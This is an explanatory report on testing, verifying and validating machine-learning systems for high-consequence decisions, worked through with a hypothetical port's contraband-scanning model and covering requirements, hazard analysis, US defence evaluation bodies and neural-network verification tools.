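# Testing, verifying and validating machine-learning systems for high-consequence decisions, and what a central evaluation body needs

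## Why learning systems are hard to test, and what a central evaluation body is

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the US government's term for checking whether a system does what it should. Engineers have done this work on aircraft, weapons and software for decades. But a growing share of software consists of machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. The older test methods apply only partly to these models. This matters most for high-consequence decisions, where a single error can cause death, loss of liberty, or severe financial or security harm.

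A hypothetical port X-rays every cargo container, and a model uses the scans to flag containers that inspectors should open. A miss can let weapons into the country, while a false alarm takes up hours of inspectors' time and delays lawful goods. The port authority has to decide whether to rely on the model and what evidence to base that decision on.

### What testers ask of ordinary software

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A system can pass verification and fail validation, because the requirements may be wrong.

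Suppose that before it bought the model the port ran a conventional program with one rule: flag any container whose measured weight differs from its declared weight by more than 5 per cent. To verify the program, a tester enters differences of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 per cent and reads the line of code that makes the comparison. If the program flags only the last of these, it meets the requirement. The tester can also be confident about 6 per cent and 60 per cent, since the same line handles them all. Validation requires evidence from outside the code that weight differences lead inspectors to contraband, because smugglers may declare the right weight.

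Testers also classify tests by when they run them and why. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find and fix faults. Operational testing has typical users work with the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it is fit for use. For the weight program, ordinary inspectors might use it on a busy night shift, with a weighbridge that has drifted out of calibration.

All of this depends on a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to decide whether a given output is right or wrong. The 5 per cent rule is a complete specification. Much of what people have called artificial intelligence is similar. Expert systems and conventional grammar checkers follow rules that humans wrote, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes them, from a tester's point of view,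 as "just software". The new difficulties in testing come almost entirely from learning.

### Where a trained model's behaviour comes from

To train the port's model, developers first collect scans of containers that inspectors have opened, and label each scan with what the inspectors found. The model itself is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in the brightness of every pixel in a scan and returns a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (contraband). At the start the parameters have arbitrary values and the scores are worthless. For each example, the training software compares the score with the label, works out how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

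new parameter = old parameter − (step size × rate of change of the error)

In the simplest model of this kind, logistic regression with its standard measure of error, the error changes with each parameter at a rate of (score − label) × input. Suppose a container held contraband, so its label is 1, and the model scored it 0.3. If the input attached to one parameter was 1, the rate is −0.7, and with a step size of 0.1 the software raises that parameter by 0.07. A similar scan will now score a little higher. The software repeats this over all the examples, usually many times.

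Developers choose the formula, the examples and the step size, but training sets the final values of the parameters, and nobody writes down what contraband looks like. The mathematics resembles that of familiar statistical methods, as the Department of Defense points out, but models that process images may have hundreds of millions of parameters and language models may have billions. Those parameters also generally lack a straightforward meaning in terms of the problem. A coefficient in a traditional regression might measure how much risk rises with each extra tonne, but no single parameter in the port's model has that kind of meaning.

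Testers must therefore also examine the data and the software that prepares them. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023) makes this point about the whole data pipeline and warns that an attacker can subvert a learned component just by altering a configuration file. At the port, a new setting in the program that compresses scans could change which containers the model flags, even if nobody changed the model.

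### What breaks

The port cannot write a rule for scans equivalent to the 5 per cent rule. It can state that the model should flag containers that hold contraband, and an inspector can open a container to check whether the model was right. But nobody can state which patterns of pixels call for a flag, which is largely why the port needs a model. The port can require the model to flag 95 per cent of containers with contraband, and testers can check that figure, but it does not specify which containers would be acceptable to miss.

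Testers also cannot make up for the missing specification by trying every input. A program that depends on five yes-or-no questions has only 32 possible inputs, and a tester can easily run them all. For a modest greyscale scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, the number of possible images is 256 to the power of one million, which is about 2.4 million digits long. Nearly all of those images are noise that no scanner would produce, but the realistic ones still far outnumber any test set, so testers have to take a sample and draw inferences from it.

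Such inferences are safe only if similar inputs get similar outputs. Aircraft largely meet this condition because of physics. Their performance changes smoothly within known limits, and engineers know where to expect exceptions, such as close to the speed of sound. For most learned models, engineers have no theory for predicting where the exceptions lie. According to the Department of Defense, very small changes in input can produce sharply different outputs, a property testers call brittleness, and these sharp changes can occur anywhere in the range of inputs rather than mainly at its edges. Standard experimental design, in which testers measure chosen points and interpolate between them, therefore tends to overestimate how predictable the system is. Testers need to characterise average and worst-case performance separately, and for the worst case they need to search for failures, using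 each result to choose the next test. Even reproducing a failure can be difficult. If the port rescans a container that has shifted a few centimetres on its trailer, the flag may disappear.

Smugglers could also look for weaknesses in a brittle system, though it is less clear how easily they could exploit them. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, found that published research on attacks mostly assumes the attacker has unimpeded access to the model. The committee thought such attacks were unlikely to be practical against military systems with ordinary protections.

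Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. A calculation shows what it can do to a test result. Suppose the port's model flags 95 per cent of contraband containers on familiar shipping routes but only 60 per cent on a new route, where exporters pack goods differently. At the time of the test, 90 per cent of contraband arrives by the familiar routes. The overall detection rate, which is the share of real targets that the system flags, is then

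0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.915.

A year later half of the contraband comes by the new route:

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.775.

The model now misses 225 of every 1,000 containers with contraband, up from 85, although its parameters have not changed. The old weight program would still have applied its rule correctly after the same shift, even if the rule had become much less useful. With the model, the measured detection rate goes out of date. A system's operating conditions state the range of inputs, settings and users for which it is approved. They are meant to guard against this problem, but they help only if someone notices when the traffic has moved outside them.

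The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. A programmer who changes one line of conventional code can often work out which functions the change affects and retest those. Retraining can change every parameter at once, so test results for the old version are weaker evidence about the new one, and some systems continue to learn while in use. Military testing organisations did not develop around systems that change like this. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the department "is not well postured yet" to test AI or any other software that needs continuous updating, although he rated the services' testers as the best in the world. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the department, called for a move to continuous testing. If results from the field go into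 the next round of training, testing with users is also part of development, and the National Academies found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI.

Finally, a learned model is harder to repair than a conventional program. If the weight program makes an error, a tester can find the faulty comparison, correct it and confirm that the fault has gone. When the model misses pistols packed among engine parts, the tester has no faulty line to correct, because the error comes from the combined effect of millions of parameters, which were set by the training examples. According to the Department of Defense, techniques for explaining a model's outputs can sometimes give insight into when and why it fails. In practice, developers often add examples of what the model missed and retrain it, which gives them a new version to test.

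Existing knowledge is still useful despite these difficulties. The National Academies committee held that the basic principles of systems engineering apply to AI as they do to aircraft and are the right place to start.

### What an evaluation body could be

An evaluation body is an organisation that runs, coordinates or accredits testing for several others. It might be a laboratory with its own staff and test data, to which agencies send their models, a small office that sets common methods and leaves the testing to others, or an office that inspects and approves outside laboratories. If twenty ports buy scanning models from the same three vendors, such a body could save each port from devising its own test and producing results that nobody can compare with the others. The United States has had something similar for weapons since 1983, when Congress created the office of the Director, Operational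 Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The director sets policy and procedures for operational testing, and the office oversees around 235 programmes, according to the Department of Defense.

### The 2020 proposal

The proposal for a coordinating body devoted to machine learning owes much to *Building Trust Through Testing*, which the consulting firm WestExec Advisors released on 5 October 2020. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Gabrielle Chefitz of WestExec wrote the report. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on the future of AI, funded it and recommended a contract of $540,000 to produce and distribute it. In July 2020, a federal commission on AI and national security, NSCAI (2020), had already urged the Department of Defense to develop an AI testing framework and tools for setting up new testbeds.

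Flournoy argued that the department's established testing enterprise did not suit AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that hosted a discussion of the report, lists brittleness, data availability and the integration of models into complex systems among the obstacles the report identifies. According to CSET's summary, the report also ties these technical problems to trust, arguing that robust testing gives people grounds to trust a system and so speeds up its deployment. Not everyone in the department saw testing that way. Jane Pinelis, who ran testing at the JAIC, spoke of a fear that it could become a "bottleneck", according to a FedScoop article that CSET republished. Both views can be right, since a test can delay a first release and still persuade users to adopt the system afterwards. Determining which effect is larger would require empirical evidence beyond the authors'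 experience in government.

The report makes 11 recommendations, by the count in ITEA's *T&E for Cybersecurity and Readiness* (2020), an issue of the testing profession's journal that carried the authors' executive summary. The main proposals fall into these groups:

- **Organisation.** The authors wanted a TEVV coordinating body within the Office of the Secretary of Defense. FedScoop described a cross-functional team, with members from across the services, that would report to the deputy secretary's office. It would spend most of its time on testing research but would also assess specific models.
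- **Rules.** A tailored, risk-based framework would govern the testing and safety of machine learning. Flournoy's reason was that no single approach could fit every system.
- **Research and red-teaming.** The department would invest in priority research with industry and universities. Flournoy also called for spending on red teams, groups that attack a system to expose its weaknesses, because "the adversary gets a vote".
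- **Money.** Congress would grant new budget authority, since existing regulations left the department too little flexibility to buy testing tools and studies from private firms.
- **Borrowing from industry.** Chefitz pointed to simulation, to standards for safety-critical systems and to the lessons of accidents with self-driving vehicles.

The report draws partly on interviews with some JAIC officials, who worked inside the enterprise it was meant to change. The organisational idea also lasted. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* records that both armed services committees in Congress put cross-functional teams for model assessment into their versions of the fiscal 2026 defence act.

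### What the National Academies found

The 2023 study, for which a committee closely examined the Air Force, provides a check on the WestExec diagnosis. Its main finding was that the Air Force had not given AI testing the priority it had historically given to testing everything else. The service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and relied on ad hoc procedures for each project. The committee concluded that without significant improvement the Air Force would be unable to incorporate AI into its systems successfully.

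This is a strong conclusion to draw from limited evidence, and the committee acknowledged the limits. The lack of formal guidance made it hard to evaluate the service's methods at all. There were also few fielded systems to evaluate. In April 2021, research and development money funded 74 of 80 Air Force projects involving AI, and procurement money funded the other 6, according to government figures reproduced by the National Academies. The projects that the committee reviewed had mostly followed sound commercial practice. The finding is therefore better evidence that institutions were missing than that the tests were bad.

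The committee also proposed a different remedy from WestExec's, which was a body to coordinate the whole department. The committee wanted one senior official with authority over AI testing in the Air Force and Space Force. It had found that nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs could impose the necessary changes. The Air Force had appointed a chief of AI test and operations in 2022, but had not given the post that much authority.

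Some of the missing guidance has since appeared. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), from the department's AI office (CDAO), describes work on best practices for testers without machine-learning expertise, and the developmental testing guidebook followed in February 2025. Despite the guidance and appointments, testers still have to work out what requirements to test an AI system against, whether the system is new or already in service. The National Academies committee called this difficulty fundamental and persistent.

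## Writing requirements for a system that has no fixed specification

Before anyone can test the port's model, the port authority has to state what it requires. In this invented example, the authority wants the model to detect at least 95 per cent of containers with contraband and to wrongly flag at most 2 per cent of harmless containers (the false-alarm rate). But a model could meet both limits and still miss every pistol, if fewer than 5 per cent of the containers with contraband hold pistols. It could also perform worse than the inspectors who read the scans today. The authority needs further statements to rule out such failures, and five kinds of statement can serve much of the purpose of a specification.

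| Substitute for a specification | Example for the port |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Dry general cargo, two named types of scanner, inspectors with a current licence |
| Requirements on training and test data | Scans from both scanner types and every major route, with labels from opened containers |
| Error limits for each kind of case | At least 95% detection overall, a higher figure for firearms, at most 2% false alarms |
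| Properties that must always hold | The flag stays the same if the container sits 5 cm further along its trailer |
| Comparison with the present method | No more missed firearms than the port's inspectors on the same scans |

All of these depend on assumptions about the world outside the model. The software researchers Zave and Jackson expressed the dependence in a formula, which *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies to machine learning:

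D, S ⊨ R

Here D stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for what the machine must do and R for what people want to be true in the world. The formula means that R follows from D and S together. At the port, R is that inspectors open 95 per cent of contraband containers before they leave the port, and S is that the model flags 95 per cent of them. D includes the assumption that inspectors open every flagged container. If they have time for only two thirds of the flagged containers, chosen at random, they open 0.95 × 2/3, or about 63 per cent, of the contraband containers, so R is not met even though the model meets S. With a learned model, D also includes the assumption, perhaps never written down, that the training data resemble the port's traffic.

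### From a mission need to hazards

Writing requirements starts with the mission need, which here is to stop contraband leaving the port. The statement of that need should not mention AI. The Department of Defense guidebook treats the use of AI as a design choice and advises against making it a requirement, so the authority remains free to hire more inspectors or buy better scanners instead.

A hazard analysis then works out how the need could go unmet. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. The version in *RL-STPA* (2026) has five steps, and the port could apply them as follows:

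1. **Define the purpose.** The loss to prevent is a weapon entering the country, and the hazard is a container with a weapon leaving the port unopened. Losses can also be less tangible. *E-LENS* (2025) gives fairness, assets and reputation as examples, so the port might add unjustified delays to one country's exporters.
2. **Model the control structure.** The scanner sends an image to the model, the model sends a flag to an inspector, and the inspector holds or releases the container.
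3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The model does not flag a weapon, the flag arrives after the gate has opened, or the inspector dismisses a correct flag.
4. **Find out why they might occur.** Dense machinery hides the weapon, the network slows down at peak hours, or forty false alarms in one shift have taught the inspector to ignore flags.
5. **Derive safety requirements.** The model must reach a stated detection rate for dense cargo, the gate must stay shut until a result arrives, and a second person must approve each dismissal.

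Testers can check each of these requirements, though only the detection rate concerns the model's accuracy. The late flag is the sort of failure STPA is meant to find. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that older methods looked for parts that break, whereas STPA also covers unsafe interactions between parts that work correctly. Here the model, the network and the gate might each perform within their own limits, and the flag could still arrive late.

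STPA takes a lot of expert labour, and according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) it is used mainly in fields such as aviation, where losses are severe. A port that screens for weapons can justify the effort. For other systems, a team could use a HAZOP, a structured review of how each function might deviate from its purpose. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts either process, but requires the team to understand every way the learned component could contribute to a hazard, and whether anyone could detect it.

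### AMLAS, stage by stage

The hazard analysis yields requirements for the whole port, and someone has to turn them into requirements for a model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a procedure for this in six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team takes the system's safety requirements, with descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component, and decides which requirements that component has to meet.
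2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates them into measurable requirements on the model, then checks that the translation preserves their intent.
3. **Data management.** The team states what the data must contain, collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and logs its decisions.
4. **Model learning.** Developers train candidate models, test them internally, select one and record why.
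5. **Model verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have not seen, or prove properties of it mathematically.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers integrate the model into the full system and test whether the system still meets its safety requirements.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the port's model misses weapons in refrigerated containers, the developers may need more scans, or the authority may have to exclude refrigerated cargo from the operating conditions. Each stage also adds a part to an assurance case, the structured argument that will support the release decision.

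During scoping, the port's team considers what else could stop a weapon before it reaches the gate. If a separate radiation detector reliably finds nuclear material, the model's requirement for detecting that material can be less strict. People are also part of the system, but the team has to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, because an inspector who passes everything the model doesn't flag adds no protection against the weapons it misses.

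The translation in the second stage is harder. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. Someone has to define "identify" in terms of the model's output, for example as drawing a box around the pedestrian that is at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. They call the difference between what people intend and what they write down the "semantic gap", and they think a complete set of requirements is very hard to formalise in an open environment.

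AMLAS always calls for two kinds of requirement on the model. Performance requirements limit its errors. Robustness requirements state which variations it has to cope with, such as a change of lighting or a failing sensor. For the port, one of each might read:

- The model shall flag at least 95 per cent of containers with contraband, on each type of scanner separately.
- The detection rate shall stay at or above 95 per cent when the container is up to 20 centimetres off centre.

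The team can check requirements like these before any model exists. Besides review by domain experts, Hawkins and colleagues suggest simulating a system that meets the requirements to see what happens. The port could write a dummy program that randomly flags 95 per cent of contraband and 2 per cent of harmless containers. On a day with 2,000 containers, it would raise about 40 false alarms. If the crews can open only 25 containers a day, the requirements are wrong.

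AMLAS covers only the learned component, and it focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning, as the port's model does. It also takes the level of acceptable risk as an input, so the authority still has to justify its 95 per cent figure.

### Where the error limits come from

One way to justify an error limit is to derive it from a safety target for the whole system. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, did so for an aircraft system that warns pilots about No Entry signs while they taxi. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. A model examines 12 camera images in turn, and the software confirms a sign if the model detects one in at least 6 of them. The system therefore fails only if the model misses the sign in 7 or more images. If p is the chance of a miss in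 one image, and misses are independent of one another, the chance of failure is

P(failure) = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1 the result is about 0.00005, a quarter of what the target allows, and the limit is reached at a p of about 0.124. Pai accordingly requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. A model that is wrong one time in ten can thus satisfy a target of 2 in 10,000.

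The result depends heavily on Pai's stated assumption that the model's misses are independent from one image to the next. Glare that hides a sign in one image may well hide it in the next. If the model always missed the sign in either all 12 images or none, the chance of failure would be 0.1, 500 times the target. The port would also be wrong to assume independence if it scanned each container 12 times from the same angle and counted the scans as 12 separate chances.

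The port has no official safety target to start from, but it can put prices on its errors. Suppose that opening a container costs $500, including the delay, and that a missed shipment of contraband costs $1 million. If the probability of contraband in a container is p, leaving it shut has an expected cost of p × $1,000,000. Inspectors should open it when

p × 1,000,000 > 500, that is, when p > 500/1,000,000 = 0.0005.

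So a container is worth opening even if the odds are almost 2,000 to 1 that it is harmless. This assumes that inspectors find all the contraband in the containers they open. If they find only 80 per cent of it, the threshold rises to 500/800,000, or 0.000625. The rule also assumes that the model's score is a true probability. Developers trained the port's model on containers that inspectors had chosen to open, and contraband is presumably more common in those than in the traffic as a whole. If so, the model's raw scores will be too high, and developers must correct them before anyone applies the threshold.

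Each kind of case also needs its own limit because some misses cost more than others. The threshold falls to 0.000005 for a missed weapon that costs $100 million and rises to 0.025 for untaxed cigarettes worth $20,000 to the treasury. A single score for "contraband" can't work with both thresholds, so the port would need separate scores for weapons and cigarettes. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example from driving, where reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much worse than reading it as 30.

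The cost threshold may conflict with the 2 per cent limit on false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every million containers hold contraband. At a threshold of 0.0005, a model flags 99 of the 100, along with about 30,000 harmless containers, so its false-alarm rate is 3 per cent. To reach 2 per cent, the port raises the threshold to 0.002, and the model now flags 91 of the 100 and about 20,000 harmless containers. The port saves about $5 million in inspections but misses 8 more shipments, at a cost of $8 million. The new threshold also implies that a miss costs only $250,000, since $500/$250,000 = 0.002. The 2 per cent limit might still be right if the port cannot find more inspectors, but the requirements should then give staffing as the reason, so that the authority can reconsider the limit when it hires.

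Comparing a new system with the existing method avoids some of this arithmetic. Hawkins and colleagues list the existing system as one source of criteria for acceptable risk, alongside standards and the views of experts and users. In their example, researchers gave the same cases to eight specialists and to a model that refers patients with retinal disease. The model classed 13 urgent cases as routine, and one of the specialists classed 20 that way.

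But the Department of Defense warns against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", because they do not specify whether the standard is the best person or the average one, or whether peak or typical performance counts. People's results also vary, especially on the kinds of task that agencies give to AI. A testable version for the port would require the model to miss no more firearms than ten named inspectors miss on average when they read the same 500 scans at normal working speed.

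### Requirements on the data

Since a model's behaviour comes from its training examples, requirements on the data are partly requirements on the model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats the source, volume, freshness and quality of data as obligations that testers can check one by one. It adds that reference examples and scoring rules increasingly serve as the specification for systems with language models.

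AMLAS asks for four properties:

- **Relevance.** The data must match the intended use. Scans from a type of scanner that the port does not own may teach the model quirks of that machine.
- **Completeness.** The data must cover the ways in which real cases vary. The combinations multiply quickly. For a model that reads 43 kinds of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues count 7 times of day, 7 types of weather and 8 degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations.
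- **Balance.** The data must contain enough of each important group. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6 per cent) although doctors would use it for both sexes.
- **Accuracy.** The labels must be right.

These properties can conflict when the important cases are rare. If one container in 10,000 holds contraband, a representative sample of 20,000 scans will contain about two examples. The Department of Defense holds that representative data are not sufficient for missions that depend on very rare events, and may even be counterproductive. The data have to show that the system succeeds under the most important conditions. The port would therefore deliberately collect or stage many more scans with weapons than its traffic would supply, and record that it had done so.

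The data must be relevant to the conditions in which the system will operate. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites two standard vocabularies for describing these conditions in the car industry, the British PAS 1883 (2020) and the international ISO 34503 (2023). Neither deals with cargo, so the port would have to write its own list. It should choose conditions that staff can observe at the time, such as whether a technician calibrated the scanner that morning, and avoid ones that nobody can check, such as "no unusual methods of concealment".

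### The objection from missing cases

The main objection to this is that no number of examples can specify behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, wrote that a training set "is not an adequate substitute for a specification". A specification such as the port's old weight rule covers every case of a given kind, possibly an infinite number, whereas a data set covers only the cases in it. A hundred thousand labelled scans do not determine how the system should handle the next one, and the dangerous cases are often the rarest in the data.

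Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the methods that ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, recommends for checking software would still apply without a specification. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods applied, even if engineers could understand the model's workings. With a specification but a model that nobody could interpret, 97 per cent of the testing methods applied, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods did.

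They proposed writing down as much as possible and leaving only the rest to learning. Nobody can fully define a pedestrian, but a necessary condition might be that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. A sufficient condition might be a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected. People in wheelchairs are pedestrians but don't meet the sufficient condition, so the model has to classify cases that meet only the necessary one. Other partial rules describe how the output should respond to changes in the input. An invariant, for example, is a change that must not affect the output, such as moving the port's container 5 centimetres along its trailer.

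A condition that mentions arms and legs is itself hard to specify, because software must recognise an arm to check it. Rules work best when they refer to something an instrument measures directly. Invariants also need to accompany error limits, because a model that never flags anything satisfies them by giving the same answer wherever the container stands.

The port can also enforce some rules outside the model. Very dense cargo blocks X-rays and appears black in a scan, so an ordinary program could send every container with a large black region to an inspector, whatever score the model gives. Salay and Czarnecki call this a safety envelope, in which conventional code guarantees the critical behaviour and the learned component works within the limits that code sets. The program can also send scans that fall outside the operating conditions to an inspector.

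Partial rules and limits of use can therefore be enough for the authority to decide whether to rely on the model for a stated purpose, because that decision does not require knowing the right output for every conceivable scan. Whether they are enough depends largely on whether staff or software can recognise the cases that the requirements leave out. They can recognise a new type of scanner, but not a new way of hiding pistols in ordinary cargo on a familiar route, which falls within the operating conditions and breaks no written rule. The only requirement that covers such cases is the port's overall error limit, so the port should open some unflagged containers at random to find out what the model is missing.

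The reply is also easier to make than to carry out. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepts that data may sometimes be the only way to specify a function, but the specification is complete only if the data are representative. Practitioners have little help in judging whether they are. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), an interview study of safety-critical applications, four interviewees reported a lack of guidelines for selecting training data. Six said they lacked requirements for the variety of data and criteria for when a data set is complete. Official rules do not yet fill this gap for US defence systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page for testers, refers them to guidebooks because formally approved policy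 is not yet available.

### When testers cannot agree on the right answer

People often discover a flawed requirement when they start to label test cases. Suppose two experienced inspectors reviewing the port's test set disagree about a deactivated rifle on its way to a museum. Both can see the rifle, but they disagree because the requirement uses the word "contraband" and nobody has defined it for this case.

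The disagreement can decide whether a model passes. Suppose both inspectors label 180 containers as contraband, and only one of them labels another 20 as contraband. The model flags 176 of the 180 and 6 of the 20. If the disputed containers do not count as contraband, the detection rate is 176/180, or 97.8 per cent, and the model passes. If they do count, the rate is 182/200, or 91 per cent, and the model fails. A larger test set would not help, because it would contain the same kinds of dispute.

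Other disagreements arise because the evidence is unclear. At a port, opening the container settles most of these. A doctor may have no equivalent check, in which case the method of settling disputes affects the result. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled images. When the researchers replaced majority votes with labels the same specialists had agreed on through discussion, the model's errors fell by 30 per cent in relative terms, so a tester who saw only the majority-vote figures would have judged the model too harshly.

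*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes the lack of a reliable right answer, which testers call the oracle problem, as one of the overarching difficulties in testing machine learning. It gives two ways to test without such an answer. Metamorphic testing checks relations between outputs, such as the port's rule about moving the container. In differential testing, testers give the same input to several models built for the same job and investigate any case where the outputs differ. The port could run scans through models from three vendors, but comparing the results would not reveal a weapon that all three missed.

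The authority has to decide whether the museum's rifle is contraband, because neither technique can determine this. It then has to write the answer into the requirements, with a labelling rule that gives the same result when two inspectors apply it separately. It should do both before anyone sees the model's scores, because once the vendor knows that one definition gives 97.8 per cent and the other 91, it has an obvious reason to prefer the first.

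## Checking a trained model by proof and by attack

Testers can check some of the port's requirements on the model itself before they turn to large sets of test data. In formal verification, software tries to prove that the model's output stays within stated limits for every input in a defined set. In adversarial testing, people or programs search that set for an input that produces an output outside the limits. One such input, called a counterexample, disproves the claim that the model stays within the limits, but a search that finds none does not prove it.

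The port requires the flag to stay the same when a container sits 5 centimetres further along its trailer. Testers could try a thousand positions on a thousand scans and see no change, but only a proof would cover the positions in between.

### A proof on a very small network

Most verification tools work on neural networks, and the port's model is one of these. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the parameters, and many then apply a function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

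ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here is a network with two inputs, two such units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

Suppose x1 can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, x2 can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and y must be at least 0.7.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the range of each quantity in turn. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The lowest y that the method can guarantee is the lowest h1 minus the highest h2:

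1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6

This is below 0.7, so interval arithmetic fails to prove the claim. Yet the claim is true. For h1 to be 1.3, x1 has to be 0.9, and for h2 to be 0.7, x1 has to be 1.1. It cannot be both at once. A better method remembers how h1 and h2 depend on the inputs:

y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2

Since x2 is at least 0.4, y is at least 0.8, which proves the claim.

The ReLUs are what make larger problems hard. Suppose that x1 now also lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The difference x1 − x2 then runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so the second ReLU sometimes cuts it to zero and sometimes doesn't. A solver can replace the ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it on this range, h2 ≤ 0.5 × (x1 − x2) + 0.1. It follows that

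y ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5 × (x1 − x2) − 0.1 = 0.5 × x1 + 1.5 × x2 − 0.1 ≥ 0.7.

That is just enough. To prove that y is at least 0.75, the solver has to split the problem into two cases. When x1 is at least x2, y equals 2 × x2, which is at least 0.8. When x1 is smaller than x2, h2 is zero and y equals x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.8. Each case is easier than the original problem, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU. A network with 300 ReLUs could need 2 to the power of 300 cases, a number with 91 digits.

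### From ACAS Xu to current solvers

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had first stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, using less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so a fault could still lie between the encounters tested.

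Reluplex searches for a counterexample and counts the property as proved if none can exist. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way to find values that satisfy many linear conditions at once. It temporarily allows the input and output of a ReLU to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after five repairs. Often it had to split only about 10 per cent of the ReLUs before the bounds determined the case for the rest. On eight simple test questions, the best general-purpose solver answered three within four hours, while Reluplex answered all eight.

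Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. Checking a property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the program timed out on the other 4. They also found an input for which one network's advice contradicted the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

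Solvers have improved quickly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three solvers settled all 186 questions in the ACAS Xu benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The best solvers now combine the straight-line bounds and the splitting shown above, and run them on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team that had won four years in a row by 2024, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The competition also grew from 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 teams and 24 benchmarks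 in 2026.

| Benchmark in 2026 | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

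The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGGNet16 result is less impressive than it looks, because some of the 18 questions let only a single pixel change. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundredth of the size, yet no solver proved any of them robust on even one question, and α,β-CROWN found a permitted change that altered the answer in 36 of the 45. A buyer could not have predicted this from the networks' accuracy on German test images, which is between 82 and 96 per cent.

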